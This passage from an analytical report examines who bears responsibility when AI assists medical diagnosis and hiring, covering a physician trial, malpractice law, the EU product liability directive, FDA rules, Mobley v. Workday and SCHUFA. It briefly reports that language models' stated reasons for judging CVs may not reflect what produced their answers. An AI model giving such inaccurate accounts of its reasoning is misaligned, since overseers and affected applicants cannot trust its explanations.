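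The groups had similar accuracy before they saw the AI's advice. Physicians in the equal-sharing group and the reminder group then changed their answers about equally often, and more often than the control group did. It is hard to explain why one of these two groups ended up less accurate than the control group and the other much more accurate. GPT-5.2 would probably get most licensing exam questions right, so changing more answers should have helped both. Comparing how often each group changed wrong answers to right ones, and right answers to wrong ones, would show what happened.

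The experiment was also small. Of 105 physicians, nine failed attention checks, which left exactly 24 in each of the four groups. The reminder group gave 30 more correct answers out of 240 than the control group. Liu and Wu describe simple randomisation, which would produce four equal groups only about once in 900 trials of this size. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a platform that kept recruiting until each group was full, but that would mean the assignment was not quite as described.

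Liu and Wu entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards, but this is less worrying than it sounds because they had filed a plan on another site, AsPredicted, before collecting data. The journal's editor made an exception because the risk of bias seemed low, but warned readers to judge the claims carefully.

The calibration scores do not seem to fit the formula in the paper. Liu and Wu say they converted confidence to a scale from 0 to 1, scored each diagnosis as 1 if correct and 0 if not, and took the absolute difference. By that formula, a score of 0.040 would require physicians to be implausibly good at judging which of their diagnoses were correct. Even if physicians in the reminder group had given every correct diagnosis the maximum confidence of 7, their average confidence in the wrong ones would have to be below 2.

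The scores make more sense as average confidence minus average accuracy. Average confidence would then be about 74% in the control group, 79% with full responsibility, 88% with equal sharing and 76% with reminders. On this reading, the gap shrank with reminders because physicians were right more often, while their confidence was about the same as the control group's. The equal-sharing group would be the most confident and the least accurate, which would be worrying if it held up in a larger trial.

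No patients or careers were at risk in this experiment, and reading a statement on a screen is very different from fearing a lawsuit. Liu and Wu acknowledge that the reminders might also lose their effect in a clinic. Clinicians in Kenya seldom followed AI Consult's red alerts in full. Still, the results are a reason to be careful about dividing responsibility equally without saying who has to do what. They do not count against the proposals from Lang and Smith and their colleagues, which give each party its own duties.

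### Whom the public holds responsible

Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine*, asked 1,653 people in Germany about a physician who examines a patient for breast cancer. The physician gets correct or incorrect advice from either a colleague or an AI, and then follows or rejects it. Participants rated each party's moral responsibility from 0 to 6. The table gives the averages across correct and incorrect diagnoses.

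| Party | Advice from a colleague | Advice from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Treating physician | 5.02 | 5.22 |
| Adviser (colleague or AI) | 3.49 | 1.78 |
| Hospital management | 2.70 | 3.10 |
| Colleague's instructors or AI's developers | 1.86 | 2.63 |

When the diagnosis was wrong, the humans' responsibility ratings totaled 13.70 with an AI adviser and 15.77 with a human one. Including the AI's rating raised the first total to 15.56, almost the same as with a human adviser. Krügel and colleagues call the lower human total a responsibility gap, because part of the responsibility went to a machine that cannot be held accountable.

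People still hold the remaining humans responsible. When software replaced the human colleague, participants gave the physician, the managers and the developers higher responsibility ratings than their counterparts in the scenario without AI. They rated the developers 3.56 when the physician followed wrong advice from the AI, and 1.14 when the physician wrongly rejected good advice. The physician's rating was about the same in both cases. The public therefore seems to agree with Smith and colleagues that developers share responsibility, but it still holds the physician most responsible.

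Such ratings cannot settle who deserves blame, but they may affect how people behave. Krügel and colleagues worry that doctors and managers might tolerate more errors if some of the blame falls on an AI. In interviews for *Exploring doctors’ perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer* (2025), most doctors said responsibility stays with them and their team, but there was concern that future doctors might feel less responsible. Patients in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) wanted an identifiable physician behind every decision. The physicians accepted that role, although they had no control over how the AI worked. One would have preferred developers to share the responsibility but thought this unlikely.

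## Who pays when a joint diagnosis is wrong

A patient who wants compensation has to find someone with a legal duty to pay it, and that may not be the person most to blame. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an article in *The BMJ*, gives the example of an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same lump as highly suspicious for cancer. The doctor can follow the AI and order a biopsy, or override it and send the patient home.

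| | The lump is cancer (AI right) | The lump is a cyst (AI wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows the AI | The biopsy finds the cancer, and a claim is unlikely | The patient has an unnecessary procedure and may have a claim if it causes injury |
| Doctor overrides the AI | The diagnosis comes late, and the doctor may be liable for the delay | The patient avoids a biopsy, but the doctor has spent time justifying and documenting the decision |

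The doctor is most exposed to a lawsuit after overriding a correct warning, because the patient's lawyer can show the court the alert that the doctor dismissed. A needless biopsy seldom causes lasting injury. A doctor who thought mainly about lawsuits would therefore order one even when confident that the lump was a cyst. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of this caution among their radiologists, but the radiologists were in an experiment and could not be sued over their decisions.

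### What the patient has to prove

To hold a doctor liable under English law, a patient must prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury, each on the balance of probabilities (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*). A claim can fail on causation alone. For example, many thyroid cancers grow slowly, so a delay of a few months in diagnosis may have made no difference.

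The standard of care is what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would do, and courts leave much of that judgment to the profession. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient who received neither a relaxant drug nor physical restraint was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy. Doctors at the time disagreed about these precautions, and the court found no negligence. Under the resulting rule, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. In *Bolitho* (1997), the court made clear that this opinion must have a logical basis.

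Following usual practice protects doctors who reject good AI advice. If competent endocrinologists normally decide on biopsies from their own reading of the ultrasound, a doctor who did the same has a strong defence even if the AI was right. A doctor who departs from usual practice because an AI recommended it takes a bigger legal risk, even if such departures help patients on average.

This protection may not last. Berz quotes Froomkin and colleagues, who predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would require doctors to use diagnostic machines once the machines were demonstrably superior. Courts can also reject a usual practice as illogical. In *Marriott* (1999), a small risk of serious harm made it indefensible not to refer a patient for further investigation. A lawyer could argue that a strong warning of cancer likewise left no good reason to skip a biopsy.

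Berz argues that a doctor has a duty to follow an AI only if an institution has endorsed the tool and the doctor has enough information to judge its output for the patient in question, so better average accuracy alone is not enough. That seems right for an alert with no known error rate. But average accuracy is also evidence about the individual patient. If a hospital had told its doctors that a third of the lumps they considered benign but the tool flagged were cancer, doing nothing about such a lump would be hard to defend, even if the software were opaque.

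### How mock jurors judge a missed diagnosis

In the United States, a jury may decide whether the doctor met the standard of care. According to AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 US adults a vignette about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether an AI had also read the scan, what it found and whether participants learned its error rate. Participants judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table combines AZmed's figures for the brain bleed with others from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* and Medicine@Brown (2025).

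| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI found it, and participants learned that half its alarms are false | 48.8% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. The share of people siding with the patient was about 17 percentage points higher when the AI was correct than when there was no AI. An AI that made the same mistake gave the radiologist little protection. In that version 50.0% sided with the patient, compared with 56.3% when there was no AI, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer and 63.5% when it had not.

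The effect of the false alarm rate is strange. If half of the AI's alarms are real, a flagged scan has a 50% chance of showing a brain bleed, which is a strong reason to look again. Participants seem to have concluded instead that the AI was unreliable and the radiologist could ignore it. At a real trial, the patient's expert could point out this error in reasoning.

A second experiment, announced by Penn State in March 2026, tested whether jurors also care how the radiologist used the AI. The 282 participants (*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, preprint) read about a 50-year-old patient with a suspected stroke. The radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and a clot-dissolving drug then worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible damage. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*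 (2026), participants sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice instead of once, even though the second reading had not helped the patient. A hospital that wants double reading to improve safety as well as its defence in court would need separate evidence that it catches more bleeds.

Both experiments are about radiologists who missed something serious, so they cannot show whether jurors would forgive a doctor who followed a false alarm. Vignettes also leave out the expert witnesses and jury discussions of a real trial.

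### When the hospital or the maker is liable

American law still generally puts liability for negligence on the physician, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). AI makers have limited exposure, and hospitals may share liability depending on the facts.

A hospital can be liable for its own carelessness as well as for its employees'. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* gives the examples of deploying an untested tool and failing to train staff. A hospital could also be liable for how it configures a tool. Suppose it set the thyroid tool to flag nearly every cyst, and its doctors learned to ignore the flags. A patient whose cancer they then missed could argue that the hospital caused the delay in diagnosis.

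A patient can also sue the AI's maker. To win a negligence claim, the patient has to show that the maker was careless, but in many product liability claims the patient has to show only that the product was defective and caused the injury. Such claims will soon become much easier to bring over software in Europe.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. It explicitly counts software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. If a product is defective, the manufacturer must pay for death or injury even if it took all reasonable care. Software on the market before that date stays under the old rules, so some patients injured in 2027 will not benefit from the new ones.

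A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it and whether it keeps learning after the sale. If the product is meant to prevent harm, they must also consider any failure to prevent it. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

According to the introductory notes of the European Union's directive, warnings cannot make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration. A maker therefore probably could not escape liability by instructing doctors to check every result if it could foresee that they would skip checks when tired.

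One wrong answer does not prove that a diagnostic tool is defective. Suppose a thyroid tool misses 5% of cancers, its maker reports this honestly, and the public could not reasonably expect better. A patient whose cancer it missed may have no claim against the maker or against a doctor who relied on the tool sensibly.

The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. Because this could be nearly impossible with opaque software, the European Union has eased the burden of proof in several ways:

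1. A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the maker disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. The court presumes a defect if the maker fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such an injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
3. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is of a kind typical of that defect.
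4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, but disclosure alone could change a case. For example, the thyroid patient might learn from the maker's test results that the tool did badly on images from her clinic's type of scanner.

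The maker can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Showing that the defect came from a later software update does not protect the maker if it controlled that update.

A hospital could also count as a manufacturer if it retrained a tool without the maker's consent, in a way that the maker had not foreseen and that increased the risk. The same could apply if it built a tool for its own use. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that emergency departments often use locally developed risk scores, which regulators do not check.

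EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many will be late. In August, the law firm Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken only first steps and five with no visible progress (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Germany published its law on 27 October. Austria finished consulting on a draft in November but still had no government bill on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). An EU directive does not generally let a patient sue a private company directly, so patients in late countries may have to rely on older national law for now.

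National rules will also differ somewhat. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow the defence based on undiscoverable defects, and that the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier for patients to use the presumptions about complex products.

National negligence law still governs claims against doctors. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims but later withdrew it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were split in October over new AI liability rules.

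### Software that American regulators do not review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much diagnostic software as medical devices, but Congress exempted some decision support in 2016. The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and is not binding. To be exempt, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
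2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

The thyroid tool analyses an ultrasound image, so it is not exempt. An LLM that proposes a differential diagnosis from written notes could meet the first three conditions. The FDA lists such software as an example of a product it does not intend to regulate, provided it also meets the fourth.

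For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language how they developed and tested the software, what data they used and what patient information it needs. The output should also identify missing data. Software for urgent decisions fails this condition because the doctor has no time to review it.

One of the FDA's examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because doctors cannot see exactly what information it uses, whether the results would apply to their own patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

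Most general-purpose LLMs would struggle to meet that standard. Developers seldom describe the training data in enough detail, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, as Roy and colleagues found when LLMs judged CVs. A system like PULSE comes closer because it retrieves published research, which a doctor can read to check whether it supports the diagnosis. That may be enough to protect the patient even if nobody can check how the model reached the diagnosis.

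Finding time for that check is harder. The exemption depends on what the maker intends and provides, so software could qualify even if few doctors read the explanation. Visits at Penda Health lasted about 11 minutes, so clinicians could hardly have read several studies behind each suggestion. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that clinicians may also become less vigilant if an AI rarely makes mistakes. Doctors may therefore be less likely to review a model's suggestions independently when the model is more reliable.

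### Does keeping a clinician in the loop shift the burden?

The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this makes doctors who are already short of time the final guarantors of the software's safety, much like the "moral crumple zone" that Smith and colleagues describe. Abulibdeh and colleagues, in a *Lancet* article summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), add that such review often becomes cursory approval. The simulated AMIE study gives them some support, since reviewing physicians made many edits without improving the diagnoses.

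The strongest reply is that a doctor's involvement need not reduce the maker's liability. Under the European Union's new directive, a maker cannot pay the patient less because someone else, such as a doctor, also contributed to the harm, and it cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the patient. If a defective tool and a careless doctor together delay a cancer diagnosis, the patient can claim the full amount from the maker. Removing the doctor could also make care less safe, because the doctor may know things the AI does not, such as the result of an earlier biopsy.

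This is a good answer for defective products in Europe, but a much weaker one in the United States, where makers are less exposed to liability. It also fails when a sound tool makes one of its expected errors, because the doctor may then be the only person the patient can try to sue. Liability rules also do not give doctors any more time to check the AI. I think the *BMJ* paper is right about the doctor's workload and mostly right about American liability, but the directive removes much of the legal advantage a European maker could gain from involving a doctor.

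The legal scholar Nicholson Price, who examines the problem in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), proposes giving clinicians limited, clearly defined roles, with training and monitoring from the hospital. In the long run, Price wants regulators to test medical AI as a tool that can work without constant oversight, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). For the thyroid tool, a hospital could start with a version of Kempt and Nagel's rule and ask a second specialist about any lump that the AI flags but the first doctor considers benign. A doctor who followed that rule could cite a written standard in court, and the hospital would have to defend it.

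## Who answers for a rejected applicant: Mobley v. Workday and European law

A patient with a missed cancer can usually find out which doctor read the scan, but a rejected job applicant may never learn whether a person or a program turned them down. Derek Mobley suspected that a program had rejected him, partly because one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that take applications through Workday's software and was rejected every time. One job was at Hewlett Packard, and its requirements allegedly matched the contract work he was already doing there. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools disadvantage applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled.

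Workday says that employers make the hiring decisions. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the company said its tools consider only job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else".

### When a software supplier is the employer's agent

American federal law bans hiring discrimination by employers and by "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it did not contain enough facts to bring Workday under that law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mobley added facts, and Lin let the main claims go ahead that July (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024).

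Lin held that an outside company can be liable as an agent if an employer has handed it a function that employers traditionally perform. Rejecting applicants is such a function, and it makes no difference whether the company uses staff or software. But if an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet software is not an agent, because the software plays no part in deciding whom to reject.

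At the hearing, Lin asked about a supplier that secretly builds a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer unaware of this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the supplier were not liable either, nobody would be. Lin concluded that Congress had included agents in the law to close this kind of gap.

In the same order, Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday is an employment agency, because it does not find candidates for employers, and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination for lack of supporting facts. At that stage a judge has to assume that the facts in the complaint are true, so Lin ruled only that a supplier like the one Mobley describes can be liable. She did not decide whether Workday is such a supplier or whether its tools discriminate.

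### What disparate impact means

The surviving claims concern disparate impact, which occurs when a hiring practice screens out a protected group at a higher rate, whether or not anyone intended it. Mobley has to show a significant difference between groups, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the difference.

Suppose software screens 600 applicants under 40 and 400 applicants aged 40 or older. It passes 180 of the younger applicants and 80 of the older ones.

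selection rate, under 40 = 180/600 = 30%

selection rate, 40 and over = 80/400 = 20%

ratio = 20/30 = 0.67

The ratio is below the 80% that American regulators use as a warning sign, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. With a tenth as many applicants, the figures would be 18 of 60 and 8 of 40. The ratio would be the same, but the gap could easily be due to chance. An applicant who sues one small employer may therefore never have enough data to rule out chance, which is a practical reason to sue the supplier that many employers share.

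Suppose recruiters then interview a tenth of the people who passed, without regard to age. They interview 18 younger applicants and 8 older ones. The recruiters have treated everyone who passed equally, but an older applicant's chance of an interview is still only two-thirds of a younger one's.

Even if the plaintiff shows such a gap, the defendant can still defeat an age claim by proving that the gap came from a reasonable factor other than age, such as a skill that the job requires.

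### Fifteen thousand applicants and no finding yet

In May 2025, Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed Mobley to invite other applicants across the country to join the age claim. The group consists of people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend.

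Workday had objected that its software does not recommend applicants, because it cannot reject anyone without the employer's involvement. Lin replied that taking part in a decision includes more than rejecting people automatically. One Workday tool, for example, tells employers whether an applicant's skills are a "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" match for the job. An applicant rated "low" could belong to the group even if a recruiter made the final decision. The group would exclude anyone the software filtered out using only the employer's own criteria, because Workday's role would then be like the spreadsheet maker's.

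Lin also held that applicants who want the court to stop the practice do not have to show that they would have got the job. Their alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. The recruiter's role therefore matters less at this stage, though applicants who want money may have to show that they were qualified.

This was a preliminary ruling with a low standard of proof, and more than 15,000 people have since joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of these people. It adds that the plaintiffs' statements cover 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not, and that applicants report the same rejection or silence from both kinds of employer.

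The first point could remove many people from the group, since anyone the AI never scored does not belong in it. The second is weaker because most applications to any employer end in rejection or silence, so a list of bad outcomes would look much the same whether or not the software was biased. A useful comparison needs selection rates by age, and Workday notes that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it. In 2025 Lin had suggested using graduation years to estimate age.

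The plaintiffs also cannot use Workday's own bias-testing data, because a judge ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects it, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday can therefore say publicly that it tests its products rigorously without showing the applicants the results.

| Question | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a software supplier be liable as an employer's agent? | Lin has ruled that it can |
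| Did employers hand their screening to Workday? | Alleged |
| Do Workday's tools disadvantage older, Black or disabled applicants or women? | Alleged |
| Did Workday intend to discriminate? | Lin dismissed the claim in 2024 but would reconsider it if evidence emerged |
| Can job applicants bring disparate impact claims about age? | Lin has ruled that they can; an appeal court may disagree |
| Can applicants sue as a group? | Provisionally yes for age; Lin will hear arguments on 9 March 2027 |

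The fifth question, whether the federal age law allows applicants to bring disparate impact claims, could end the age claim. Workday argued that only employees can bring them, and Lin rejected this in March 2026. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* treats the argument as a delaying tactic. That seems too dismissive, because Workday can cite decisions by two federal appeal courts in other parts of the country. In July Lin refused to let the company appeal on this point before the case ends.

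Even if the age claim failed, others would remain. In June 2026 Lin let claims under California's discrimination law proceed, including claims by people who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, an agent is directly liable under that law for its own conduct, so the applicants do not have to prove first that an employer is liable.

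Private lawsuits like this one have become more important because the federal government has pulled back from enforcement. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, supported Mobley's case in 2024, but an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority.

### A credit score that was already a decision

A European company made much the same defence as Workday and lost. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells this score to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, make the decisions.

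The case turned on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. People have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice, the CJEU (2023), took the conditions in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The judges read this word broadly enough to include calculating a score.
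2. It must rest solely on automated processing. Software alone produced the score.
3. It must affect the person significantly. The German court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The score was itself an automated decision because the lender drew strongly on it. A passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* adds that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the parties could get round Article 22 and leave the applicant unprotected. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Lin gave a similar reason for treating suppliers as agents.

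### Applying SCHUFA to an AI shortlist

The SCHUFA judgment is about credit, and this example extends its reasoning to hiring. Suppose software scores 500 applicants, and a recruiter opens only the top 20, finds them suitable and approves the list. The recruiter has made a decision about those 20. For the other 480, the score was probably decisive, because the recruiter never opened their applications. By the court's reasoning, each of those 480 scores could be an automated decision even though a person approved the list.

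A score's influence is harder to prove in hiring than in lending. If an employer has 20 interview places for 500 people, 96% of them will miss out under any method, so the rejection of nearly everyone with a low score is weak evidence that the score determined the result. A court would have to compare the shortlist with the software's ranking. The score determined the result if the recruiter took the top 20 unchanged, but probably did not if the recruiter read all 500 applications and shortlisted only 8 of the software's top 20. Experiments in which people mostly followed a biased AI suggest that a court should look at what recruiters did, not only at what they were allowed to do.

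The parties' roles also differ. SCHUFA decided how to use people's data and then sold the result, whereas a supplier of hiring software usually processes data on the employer's behalf, so the employer would probably be making the automated decision. Because the employer is already answerable to the applicant, a court would have less of a gap in accountability to close and might be more willing to accept that a recruiter made the decision. The case for applying the SCHUFA ruling is strongest where, as in credit, an outside firm calculates the score and the employer cannot explain it.

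If Article 22 applies, the employer can automate the decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the applicant, authorised by law, or based on the applicant's explicit consent. Where the employer relies on a contract or consent, the applicant also has the right to have a person step in, to give their own view and to contest the result. The GDPR also gives applicants a right to meaningful information about how the software reached the decision, which SCHUFA had refused to provide in full.

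### What the AI Act will require from 2027

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI for filtering applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk, whoever makes the final decision. It exempts software from this category if it only does preparatory or narrow procedural work, unless the software profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them. A tool that ranks CVs would therefore generally remain high-risk even if a recruiter read every CV. According to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, the European Commission published draft guidelines on this classification in the summer of 2026.

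| Who | Main duties for hiring software |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Identify and reduce risks, including bias; use suitable training data; document the system and build in activity logs; explain its limits to employers; design it so that people can oversee it |
| Employer | Follow the supplier's instructions; put trained people with real authority in charge of oversight; check any input data it controls; watch for problems and report serious ones; keep the logs for at least six months; tell applicants that it uses the system |

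The Act requires that the people overseeing an AI system be able to understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The supplier must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. An applicant harmed by a decision based on the output can ask the employer to explain the AI's role in it.

These duties could still leave the 480 unseen. For some systems that identify people by their faces, the Act requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for hiring, and does not require anyone to read a minimum share of rejected applications.

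None of these hiring duties applies yet, although Article 22 of the GDPR already does. The duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for employment systems. If a system is already on the market by then, most private employers will be able to keep using it under the old rules until its design changes significantly.

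One amendment may make bias easier to measure. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. A supplier without data on ethnicity, for example, cannot calculate selection rates for ethnic groups. The missing ages in the Workday case show how much such gaps can matter to applicants.

### New York's test of human discretion

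New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies only if software does enough of the deciding. It covers tools whose score, classification or recommendation employers use "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules limit this to three situations:

1. The employer relies on the output alone.
2. The output counts for more than any other single criterion.
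3. The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions from other evidence, including a person's judgment.

Suppose a recruiter gives an AI interview score 40% of the weight, an English test marked by a teacher 40% and work experience 20%. The law does not apply, because the AI score counts no more than the English test. It would apply if the recruiter moved five percentage points from the English test to the AI score. A recruiter who weighs everything in their head could not say whether the law applied, and an applicant would have no way to find out.

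A covered employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates in advance. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, much as in the calculation above. The law does not require a comparison by age or disability, so a compliant audit could miss two of the three kinds of discrimination that Mobley first alleged.

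Few employers appear to comply. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer doesn't have to publish anything if it decides its recruiters keep enough discretion.

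The city has done little to resolve it. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). But in December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies, according to the report. Checking websites cannot show whether a tool is covered, because that depends on how recruiters use it.

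Connecticut, by contrast, has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, under a law known as SB 5. Mills calls this the strictest rule on employer liability in any state. It may change fewer cases than that suggests, because federal law already prevented employers from escaping liability by delegating hiring to somebody else. But it removes any advantage in arguing that the software, rather than a person, made the choice.

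### What a human decision changes in law

Suppose an employer in each place uses the same ranking software, and a recruiter always has the last word.

| Law | Effect of the recruiter's involvement |
|---|---|
| US federal discrimination law | The employer remains liable for its hiring practices. On Lin's reasoning, the supplier can be liable too if its software took part in the decision |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The article does not apply if the recruiter really decides. It may apply if the recruiter draws strongly on the score |
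| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The software is still high-risk, and competent human oversight is itself a duty |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The law does not apply if the score neither outweighs every other criterion nor overrules other evidence |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | The employer cannot use the AI as a defence, whatever the recruiter did |

Only New York's law and Article 22 can stop applying to an employer because a human is involved in the decision. Both give employers a reason to add a recruiter, but New York's test is easier to satisfy on paper because it depends on the weight an employer gives each criterion. Under Article 22, a court that followed SCHUFA would look at how often the score settled the outcome, so a recruiter's approval of every list unchanged would be evidence for the applicant.

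In a disparate impact case, the recruiter matters mainly as a possible cause of the disparity. If older applicants do equally badly at employers that never switched the software on, the bias may come from recruiters or from the jobs themselves, and the supplier has a good defence. If the gap appears only where the software is on, it helps the supplier little that a person made the final rejection. To tell these two cases apart, an employer needs records that Barcelona's employment agency could not have given a court: each applicant's score, whether anyone opened the application, and whether the recruiter departed from the ranking.
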